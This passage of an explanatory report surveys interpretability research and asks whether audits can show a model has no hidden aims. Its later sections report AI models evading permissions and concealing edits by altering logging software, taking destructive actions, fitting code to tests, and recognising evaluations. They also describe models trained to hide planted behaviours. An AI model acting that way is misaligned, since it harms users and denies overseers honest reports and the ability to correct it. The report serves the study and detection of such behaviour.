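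The team can also prove that some circuits are as small as possible, at least when adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They look for "blocking sets", groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If two blocking sets have no parts in common, a faithful circuit needs at least two parts. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly the minimum size established this way. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case, but these cases were evidently manageable.

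Hadad and colleagues thus answer part of the complexity objection, though only for small vision networks. Their guarantees cover the neighbourhoods of chosen images and would not extend to an unusual input far from all of those images. Even with a proof that a circuit matches the network, someone still has to interpret the circuit, and the same circuit may support several interpretations.

### What would settle the question

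Evidence about whether a trained network can be fully explained has to come from studying trained networks. A proof that P equals NP would remove much of the complexity barrier in theory without explaining any model, and a proof that they differ would not show whether a particular network was one of the hard cases.

Researchers could show convincingly that a full explanation is possible by producing one for a capable model. It would have to be much shorter than the model and come with a proof that it predicts the model's output for every input in a stated range and after every relevant ablation. Teams using different methods should arrive at the same explanation, or at ones they could translate into it. They would need to agree beforehand on how much error to allow and how complicated the mapping between the explanation and the model could be, because otherwise a complicated enough mapping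 could make almost any algorithm fit.

To show convincingly that a full explanation is impossible, researchers would need a lower bound, a proof that every sufficiently accurate explanation of a given model must exceed a certain length. Blocking sets already provide a limited version of this by setting a minimum number of parts for a faithful circuit. If researchers could calculate such bounds for a series of increasingly capable models, they could see whether the smallest faithful circuit stayed manageable or grew with the network. The verification software needed for this cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

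## How much of any model has been explained so far

Nobody has fully explained a capable language model, so the clearest evidence about how far full explanation can go comes from much smaller networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

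### A test of full understanding

ARC defines explaining why a model performs well as producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the parameters instead of measured on sample inputs. Some mechanistic estimates are worthless. For example, anyone can guess, without looking at the model, that a model choosing one of ten positions will be right 10 per cent of the time. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

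One way to test an explanation of a model is to compare an estimate deduced from it with one obtained by random sampling. Running the model on more random inputs makes the sampling estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A good deductive method should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that such a method always exists, given suitable hints about the model's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

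The other measure, which ARC calls surprise accounting, is stricter and counts surprise in bits. Correctly calling one coin toss carries one bit of surprise, and calling 11 in a row, a 1 in 2,048 chance, carries 11. ARC adds up the surprise in every fact about the parameters that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains in the model's accuracy. ARC says it fully understands the model if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model, because a full explanation should rely only on what training had to get right to make the model accurate, with no further coincidences.

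### Ten parameters

ARC has spent longest on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. When there are only two numbers, the network has to give the position of the smaller one.

The network for this task has two neurons and 10 parameters. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right and shows the idea more simply. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the first number, neuron A outputs 3 and neuron B outputs 0. After the second, A computes 5 − 3 = 2, while B computes 3 − 5 = −2 and outputs 0, because these neurons replace negative results with 0. After the second number, A is active only if that number is larger, and B only if the first was. The network's last four parameters turn the two neurons' outputs into a score for each position.

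The trained network does almost the same thing. For inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁, the difference between its two scores is always *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, so they vary between regions of the input plane. In four regions, knowing whether *a*₀ or *a*₁ is larger is enough to prove the network is always right. In the other two regions, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only when *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost equal.

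This gives the error rate. The network switches its answer at the line *a*₀*x*₀ = *a*₁*x*₁ instead of at *x*₀ = *x*₁, and the angle between these lines is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Both lines pass through the origin, so they enclose two thin wedges of wrong answers, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so the expected error rate is

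1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The deduction took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

The surprise in the explanation comes from the facts ARC had to check.

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
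| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ are nearly equal in the other two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains in the accuracy itself, because the calculation was essentially exact. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make *a*₀ and *a*₁ nearly equal, but it did not measure that amount. Its only firm upper limit is the number of bits in the parameters, which would be 320 if each took 32. So even for the simplest network, the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

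The method also does not scale, because ARC checked the regions one by one and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. In a much deeper network, the list of checks would contain far more bits than the parameters.

### From 32 parameters to 432

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Fully understood |
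| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, so that one calculation could cover several similar regions. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it meets the stricter test, but ARC learned enough to build a version of the network by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

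The 432-parameter network is too deep for this approach, so ARC looked for features, as researchers do in language models. It found one neuron that approximately tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent one, and another that tracks how much the most recent number raised the maximum. Three more neurons use these to compute the largest number in the sequence with one particular position left out. These values are useful for the task because they show where the largest number is and how large the second largest is. In the sequence 2, 7, 5, leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum to 5, while leaving out either of the other numbers doesn't change it.

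ARC described only these five of the network's 16 neurons. They have few strong connections, which makes them easier to interpret, as in the weight-sparse transformers, but most of the other 11 connect densely to one another. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time, but it has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors affect the final answer. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate for this network that was even as good as sampling.

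One reader of the post found a formula for the activity of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance, but the reader had not yet examined ten of the other neurons or found how the network tracks the position of the second largest number. Another reader found that almost every ablation badly damaged the accuracy, so an explanation could ignore little of the network. They described the network's state as moving along a spiral, with the angle indicating a position in the sequence. Much of this came from watching the network run, whereas ARC's test requires deducing it from the weights. The reader later derived more of it from the weights but was unsure whether the result was what ARC had asked for.

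In an August talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC still presented matching sampling as a target for future work. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) calls it a practical intermediate step that can be surprisingly difficult.

### Estimates for networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed how to estimate the average output of an untrained multilayer perceptron from its particular weights, without running it on any input. Their main example had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights.

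The method follows a distribution through the network instead of an input. The inputs come from a normal distribution, and each neuron in the first layer adds up many of them, so its total is also normally distributed. If that total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *σ*, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its average output is

*σ* / √(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ*

The averages in the next layer can be calculated from these and the weights. But the outputs are no longer normally distributed, because the neurons have cut off the negative half, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants, which are quantities that describe a distribution. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

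For a network of width *n*, sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reduce the typical error to *ε*. The best of the new algorithms needs time proportional to *n*/*ε*², provided *ε* is small enough, so for any fixed depth it beats sampling once the network is wide enough. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with polynomial activation functions and tested the algorithms on networks with more common ones. In the example with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

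Depth is a greater difficulty. When ARC launched a public contest to improve its methods, it acknowledged that they break down as networks get deeper. Entrants could also use sampling, and the networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's summary of the published entries, prepared with help from a language model. It reports that one team's deductive method cut the error of a version of ARC's algorithm by 77 per cent. Sampling on carefully chosen inputs had about an eighth of the remaining error, but used far more computation.

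Wu and colleagues conjecture that their error grows with the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in that phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the next phase. That lowers the ratio to 1/64, the same as in ARC's example, so the next phase should favour deductive methods more.

### Why training makes estimation harder

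Random weights have no purpose, so ARC can treat most relationships among neurons as small and unimportant, but training creates relationships that matter. Suppose a network does something harmful only when three internal signals are on together. Each signal is on for half of the inputs, and any two look independent, but the third is on exactly when the first two differ, so the three are never on together. An estimator that tracked only averages and pairs would put the chance of the harmful behavior at 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight.

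The estimator could track every group of three neurons, but other behaviours might depend on groups of five, and a layer of 256 neurons has about a trillion ordered combinations of five. An estimator for wide trained networks therefore needs information about which few combinations matter. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" and to update it at each step of training. One idea is to describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, and then treat the network as a typical product of that process.

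In June 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice. The researcher thinks good examples in simple models would be a huge advance, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A theoretical concern also motivates the plan to follow training from the start. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network's workings were hidden in this way, someone who had watched them form might still be able to describe them.

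Real inputs are a further problem because no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. Under ARC's plan, researchers would learn about the inputs from samples but draw conclusions about the model only from its weights. They would rely on samples only for the inputs because training may have optimised the model to look good, whereas nothing has optimised real-world data to fool anyone. ARC had spent very little time on this part of the plan.

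### Modular addition

The best-known success in reverse engineering a trained network is older than ARC's collection. In 2022, researchers found that small transformers that had learned modular addition (clock-face arithmetic) represented numbers as angles, as a summary by the research institute IAIFI explains.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock, the right answer. A network can do this by storing the sine and cosine of each angle and combining them with the rule

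cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

and a matching rule for the sine. The result encouraged hopes for full explanation because the algorithm is short, exact and familiar to mathematicians, even though nobody had programmed it.

Researchers later trained similar networks on the same kind of problem and found that they solved it in surprisingly different ways. One alternative is to average the two points on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420, the same result as adding the two angles. This method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 9 and 3, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several clocks on which the numbers are in different places.

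Both algorithms give the same answers when they work, so a researcher who had explained one network could not assume that the next used the same method. The networks themselves differ, so someone has to check each one, which would be a serious burden for developers who retrain their models often. The ambiguity in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues is a different problem, because there several explanations fitted a single network.

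The explanation of modular addition also meets a lower standard than ARC's. Recognising the algorithm explains why a network could be accurate, but is not enough to predict how often the network's approximations will produce a wrong answer. ARC mentions the modular addition work as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but thinks the field is still not close to fully understanding the networks in *AlgZoo*.

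### Tracing a language model's steps

Nobody has tried to account for every parameter of a large model in this way. Anthropic's most detailed attempt explains one response at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew what they call attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more readable substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what those layers compute instead of rewriting the activations at a single point. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers record which features are active and how strongly each one influences the others and the output. They remove the connections that contribute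 little and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main steps. They then test the diagram by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model.

In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Almost every prompt the researchers studied involved parallel routes of this kind.

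The researchers were surprised to find that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

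#### How often it works and what it omits

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure therefore does not show that Anthropic has explained a quarter of the model.

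Some of the omissions come from the method itself. The transcoder does not reproduce the original layers exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" to each graph to make up the difference. These nodes show how much the features fail to explain, but nobody can interpret them. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph does not explain why the model attends to particular tokens, even when that is the most important part of the computation. For example, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence and what happened to it there, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

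The researchers lose more detail when they simplify the graphs. Anthropic trained one model to exploit known flaws in the way it was rewarded. In the graph for a question about soup, the features for those flaws contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate", which came mostly from other features. Yet pushing the flaw features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". This is a stronger intervention than removing them, so it does not prove that they were decisive, but it shows that a weak connection may still be worth keeping.

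Some of the interventions are weaker evidence than others, because the researchers hold the early part of the model fixed while they change a feature, which guarantees that some effects will agree with the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, but they did not formally register their predictions.

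Other groups have since applied the method to open models with one to four billion parameters, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. Lindsey and colleagues expected to replace the transcoder eventually because they doubted it was the best long-term way to describe a model.

### What learned dictionaries lose

Sparse autoencoders share many of the transcoder's problems. Their most obvious shortfall is reconstruction error, the difference between the real activations and the version built from the dictionary. A small average error can hide an important omission. Suppose the payment model processes 1,000 large payments, and part B outputs 1 for 999 of them and −1 for the one to the thief's account. A dictionary that reproduced every 1 but gave 0 for the exception would account for 99.9 per cent of the squared size of B's output. Adding a feature for the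 exception would barely reduce the average error, so training would be unlikely to add one.

Barez and colleagues list several known ways in which the features themselves can be unreliable. Some features in a dictionary never activate, and others duplicate one another. A general feature may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. It may also fail to activate in cases that a narrower feature already covers. For example, a feature that seems to mean "city" might not activate for Paris because Paris has its own feature. An auditor using the "city" feature to find every case in which the model was processing a city would then miss Paris without knowing it.

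Two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features merely because they started from different random numbers, which is a deeper problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation. At least some of these differences must come from the method rather than the model. Researchers could keep only the features that recur in every run, but they would then explain less of the model and might discard features that describe something real.

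Dictionaries have also been worse than simpler tools at detecting known concepts, which helped prompt the change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. This matters more for monitoring than for full explanation, because a probe for a known concept cannot reveal unknown ones. But if a dictionary represents even a known concept worse than a simple probe does, it is hard to be confident that it captures unknown ones well.

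### A return to neurons

Some researchers now think the field gave up too early on studying neurons directly, and Goodfire published two pieces arguing this in autumn 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. Cammarata helped find that circuit in 2019 and now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons.

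Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder in neurons to the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when strongly active in a given direction, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure.

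These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity researchers ignore. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can study the model itself and avoid the errors that a learned dictionary introduces.

#### Descriptions in words

The companion paper supplies more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with about 35 billion parameters. They found that ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each input raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9 per cent, so they concentrated on the strong activations. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and described in plain language what each one responds to. The team checked the descriptions in three ways:

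- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activity from word to word. The simulation repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage that ablating the neuron had caused.
- A model used a description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

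The second check is the most informative because it tests whether the description can replace the neuron, much as Gao proposed for features. The 95 per cent figure still allows many false alarms. If a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it flags correctly. The third check shows that a description identifies something that activates the neuron strongly, but the neuron may also respond to things the description omits.

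Even good descriptions of single neurons do not explain the model as a whole. Errors could accumulate if researchers replaced many neurons with simulations at once. For example, ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter network by formula but still could not deduce how often the network was right.

Other methods describe in words the whole pattern of activations at one point in a computation. Barez and colleagues discuss Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain its activations, and LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about them. These descriptions are harder to check than descriptions of neurons, because researchers can compare a neuron's description with its activity on thousands of passages but may have no such record for a single moment in a computation. This makes it hard to tell whether a description includes structure that isn't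 there. The best check is again to intervene, by changing the part of the activations that supposedly carries a detail and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

### What would count as progress

ARC has set the nearest clear milestone, which is to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter network as closely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because a single good estimate could be luck, ARC would test the method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or preferably on networks retrained from different starting points. The method would also have to be largely automatic to work on larger networks, since the analysis of the 32-parameter network already fills two sets of notes.

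Explaining a language model's responses to randomly chosen prompts, instead of selected successes, would be a convincing advance. Researchers could fix each explanation in advance, use it to predict the effects of interventions they had not yet tried, and report how often they were right. Their explanations would need to cover attention, and they would need to show that the uninterpreted error was shrinking. A rise from a quarter of prompts explained to nearly all of them would mean much more if the standard for a satisfying explanation stayed the same.

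In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director suggests a harder test. Anyone can generate simple maths problems, give them to GPT-5.6 and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director thinks an explanation almost certainly exists, but sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding one is not much harder than training the model. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

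Even a full explanation of a model might disappoint people who hoped to read its reasoning for themselves. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek with ARC's own aim of "full, algorithmic understanding". An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate how the model behaves, and the explanation could be far too long for a person to follow. ARC therefore calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability.

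## Whether a partial explanation can show that a danger is absent

A partial explanation can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, but ruling one out requires checking every place the mechanism could be and every input that could trigger it. In the invented payment model, an auditor who notices that part B outputs −1 for the thief's account has proved that the model can release a large payment, even without understanding the rest of the model. If the auditor instead studies A and most of B and finds no problem, this does not prove that the model holds every large payment, because the exception may be in the part of B nobody has studied.

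An incomplete explanation is better at revealing a danger than at showing that none exists. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly". How much reassurance such an explanation offers depends on how likely the missing part is to contain the danger, and the usual measures of an explanation's quality are a poor guide to that likelihood.

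### How averages hide rare behaviour

Researchers often grade an explanation of part of a model by substituting it for that part and measuring how much the model's loss, or error in predicting text, rises. If the loss on one token rises by 10 units, the model gives the correct token about 1/22,000 of its former probability, so the prediction has failed completely.

Suppose an explanation omits a behaviour that one input in a million triggers, and the omission adds 10 units of loss each time. The average loss rises by

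10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001

If the model's usual loss is 2 units, this is an increase of 0.0005 per cent. Tigges and colleagues set aside weak neuron activations, and ablating those raised the error by 2.9 per cent, 5,800 times as much. Ignoring them was reasonable for the team's purpose, but an explanation with the same score could omit thousands of behaviours like this one.

A model that handles a billion requests a day would still meet the trigger about 1,000 times a day. Developers have already seen serious misbehaviour at low rates. According to *Agentic AI*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. In one case the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the software that records changes so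 that the edits would not appear. Features associated with concealment were active at the time.

Anthropic found these cases in ordinary internal testing, so rare behaviour can sometimes be detected. But a behaviour that depends on one particular input might never arise in such testing. A capable model might also keep a behaviour rare on purpose. Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview's ability to do this under the heading "Intentionally taking actions very rarely".

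### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing should still lower an auditor's estimate of the risk, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have a hidden aim, and that an audit detects it in 75 per cent of those models and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim, and the audit misses 25 of them. It also passes the other 900 models, so 25 of the 925 models that pass, or 2.7 per cent, have a hidden aim.

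In general, if *p* is the share of models with a hidden aim and *d* is the share of those aims that the audit detects, the chance that a model has a hidden aim after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The audit has cut the risk by nearly three-quarters. That reduction may be enough for a model that drafts letters, but probably not for one that could do irreversible harm. The result also depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

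| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 0% | 10% |

For a single audit, an auditor who is unsure of the detection rate can use the average of the plausible values. The value of repeated audits depends on whether their errors overlap, as with Nanda's portfolio of checks. If each audit has an independent 75 per cent chance of exposing any hidden aim, five clean audits reduce the risk to about 0.01 per cent. If the method always misses the same quarter of aims, the risk stays at 2.7 per cent. A developer who has run the same audit five times may not know which case applies.

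The figure of 75 per cent matches the result of a study that Anthropic published in March 2025, in which three of four teams detected an objective that researchers had planted in a model (recounted in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). By a standard statistical method, three successes in only four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 19 and 99 per cent, so the risk remaining after a clean audit could be as high as 8 per cent or as low as 0.1 per cent. Since all four teams studied the same model, the result also provides little evidence of how detection varies from one hidden objective to another.

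The starting figure of 10 per cent is also a guess. Someone who thinks half of all models have a hidden aim should still put the risk at 20 per cent after a clean audit with a 75 per cent detection rate. People who agree about the audit can therefore still reach different decisions about releasing the model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models so they could measure detection rates on more than one. They made each model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

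The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. It trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had displayed it. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them not to, again in two ways. The weaker method used example answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised disclosure. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and methods.

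The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. These are some of the average success rates.

| Tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
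| Chat alone | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

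The most effective tools did not use the model's internals. White-box tools, which do, raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

The choice of tool mattered less than how the team had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, whose models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If 10 per cent of models had a hidden aim and these were true detection rates, a model from the hardest group that passed the audit would still have an 8 per cent chance of having one.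 With the best tool, the agent found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest group, which would reduce that chance to 1.5 per cent for a model from that group.

This calculation makes the audit look better than it is in one respect, because the success rates do not measure false alarms. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it never has to conclude that a model has none. False alarms are a concern because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

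#### Evidence that the auditor could not use

White-box tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent using them failed to follow up. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed almost directly to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

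In another case, the same kind of tool made a large difference. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. When the tool showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, they led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With each of two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

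A stronger auditor might have learned more from the same evidence, so the benchmark does not set a limit on what white-box methods can find. It does show that an audit can come back clean because the auditor failed to interpret the available evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a study in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, so which tools work best may depend on the type of hidden behavior.

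### Whether planted aims resemble natural ones

A developer wants to know the detection rate for aims that nobody planted, and there is reason to think it is lower than the rate for planted ones. The models in AuditBench received brief extra training on one narrow behaviour. Earlier research found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that aims that emerge more gradually might be harder to find. The auditor also knew that there was something to find, as did the teams in the exercise that Amodei describes.

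Other differences made these audits harder than a real one might be. Researchers trained the models specifically not to confess, but a model with an accidental fault may not be reluctant to reveal it. Accidental faults may also be less subtle than behaviours that researchers chose to make an interesting test. The auditing agent was small and had little time.

Changing only the training method accounts for the difference between 22.2 and 51.3 per cent. Nobody knows which method best resembles the way a future model might acquire a hidden aim, so the team recommends testing tools on many kinds of model. A model may also have been trained to look harmless when inspected, in which case the rate for ordinary faults would be the wrong one to use.

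### What developers have found inside their own models

Developers now use white-box methods before releasing models, and Anthropic's system cards are the most detailed public record of this practice. In 2025 the company used one such method to cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score. In 2026 it extended these methods from individual tests to large collections of transcripts.

For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic ran an automated search of transcripts from training that flagged activations of particular features at the 99th percentile. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the system card, the search found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The search worked well for choosing which of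 many transcripts people should read, but it was less suited to establishing that the others were harmless, because a fault might activate a feature only weakly, or activate one that nobody had associated with danger.

Some of the findings concern what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. *Overview*, a summary of the same card, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from behavioural audits. The June card covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. A review of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026) adds that in coding exercises with a particular risk of cheating the grader, about 24 per cent of training episodes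 showed hidden signs that the model was taking account of being graded. This mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

These are real discoveries that someone reading only the model's answers would probably have missed. They all show that something is present in the model. When the company discusses whether something is absent, it uses more cautious language and relies on more than interpretability.

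#### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious undiscovered fault that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely. It supports this with four claims:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such a fault is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad models suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
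- The particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced one.
- The alignment assessment, which includes tests and white-box checks, makes one unlikely.

Each of the four claims is weaker than the conclusion, so the argument works only if they provide partly independent evidence, as with any layered set of checks.

For faults that appear only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It does not argue that such faults are very unlikely to exist. This is a sensible response to the problem of coverage, because the company can limit what an undiscovered fault could do without showing that there is none. But the model's safety then depends partly on the safeguards around it.

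The company lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Faults that depend on context might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk to "low" after incidents involving its models. The revision shows that evidence from use can overturn a judgement that developers made before release with full access to the model's internals.

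#### Tests that the model recognises

In November Anthropic reported a white-box measure of how often Mythos 5.2 acted on the belief that it was in a test. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

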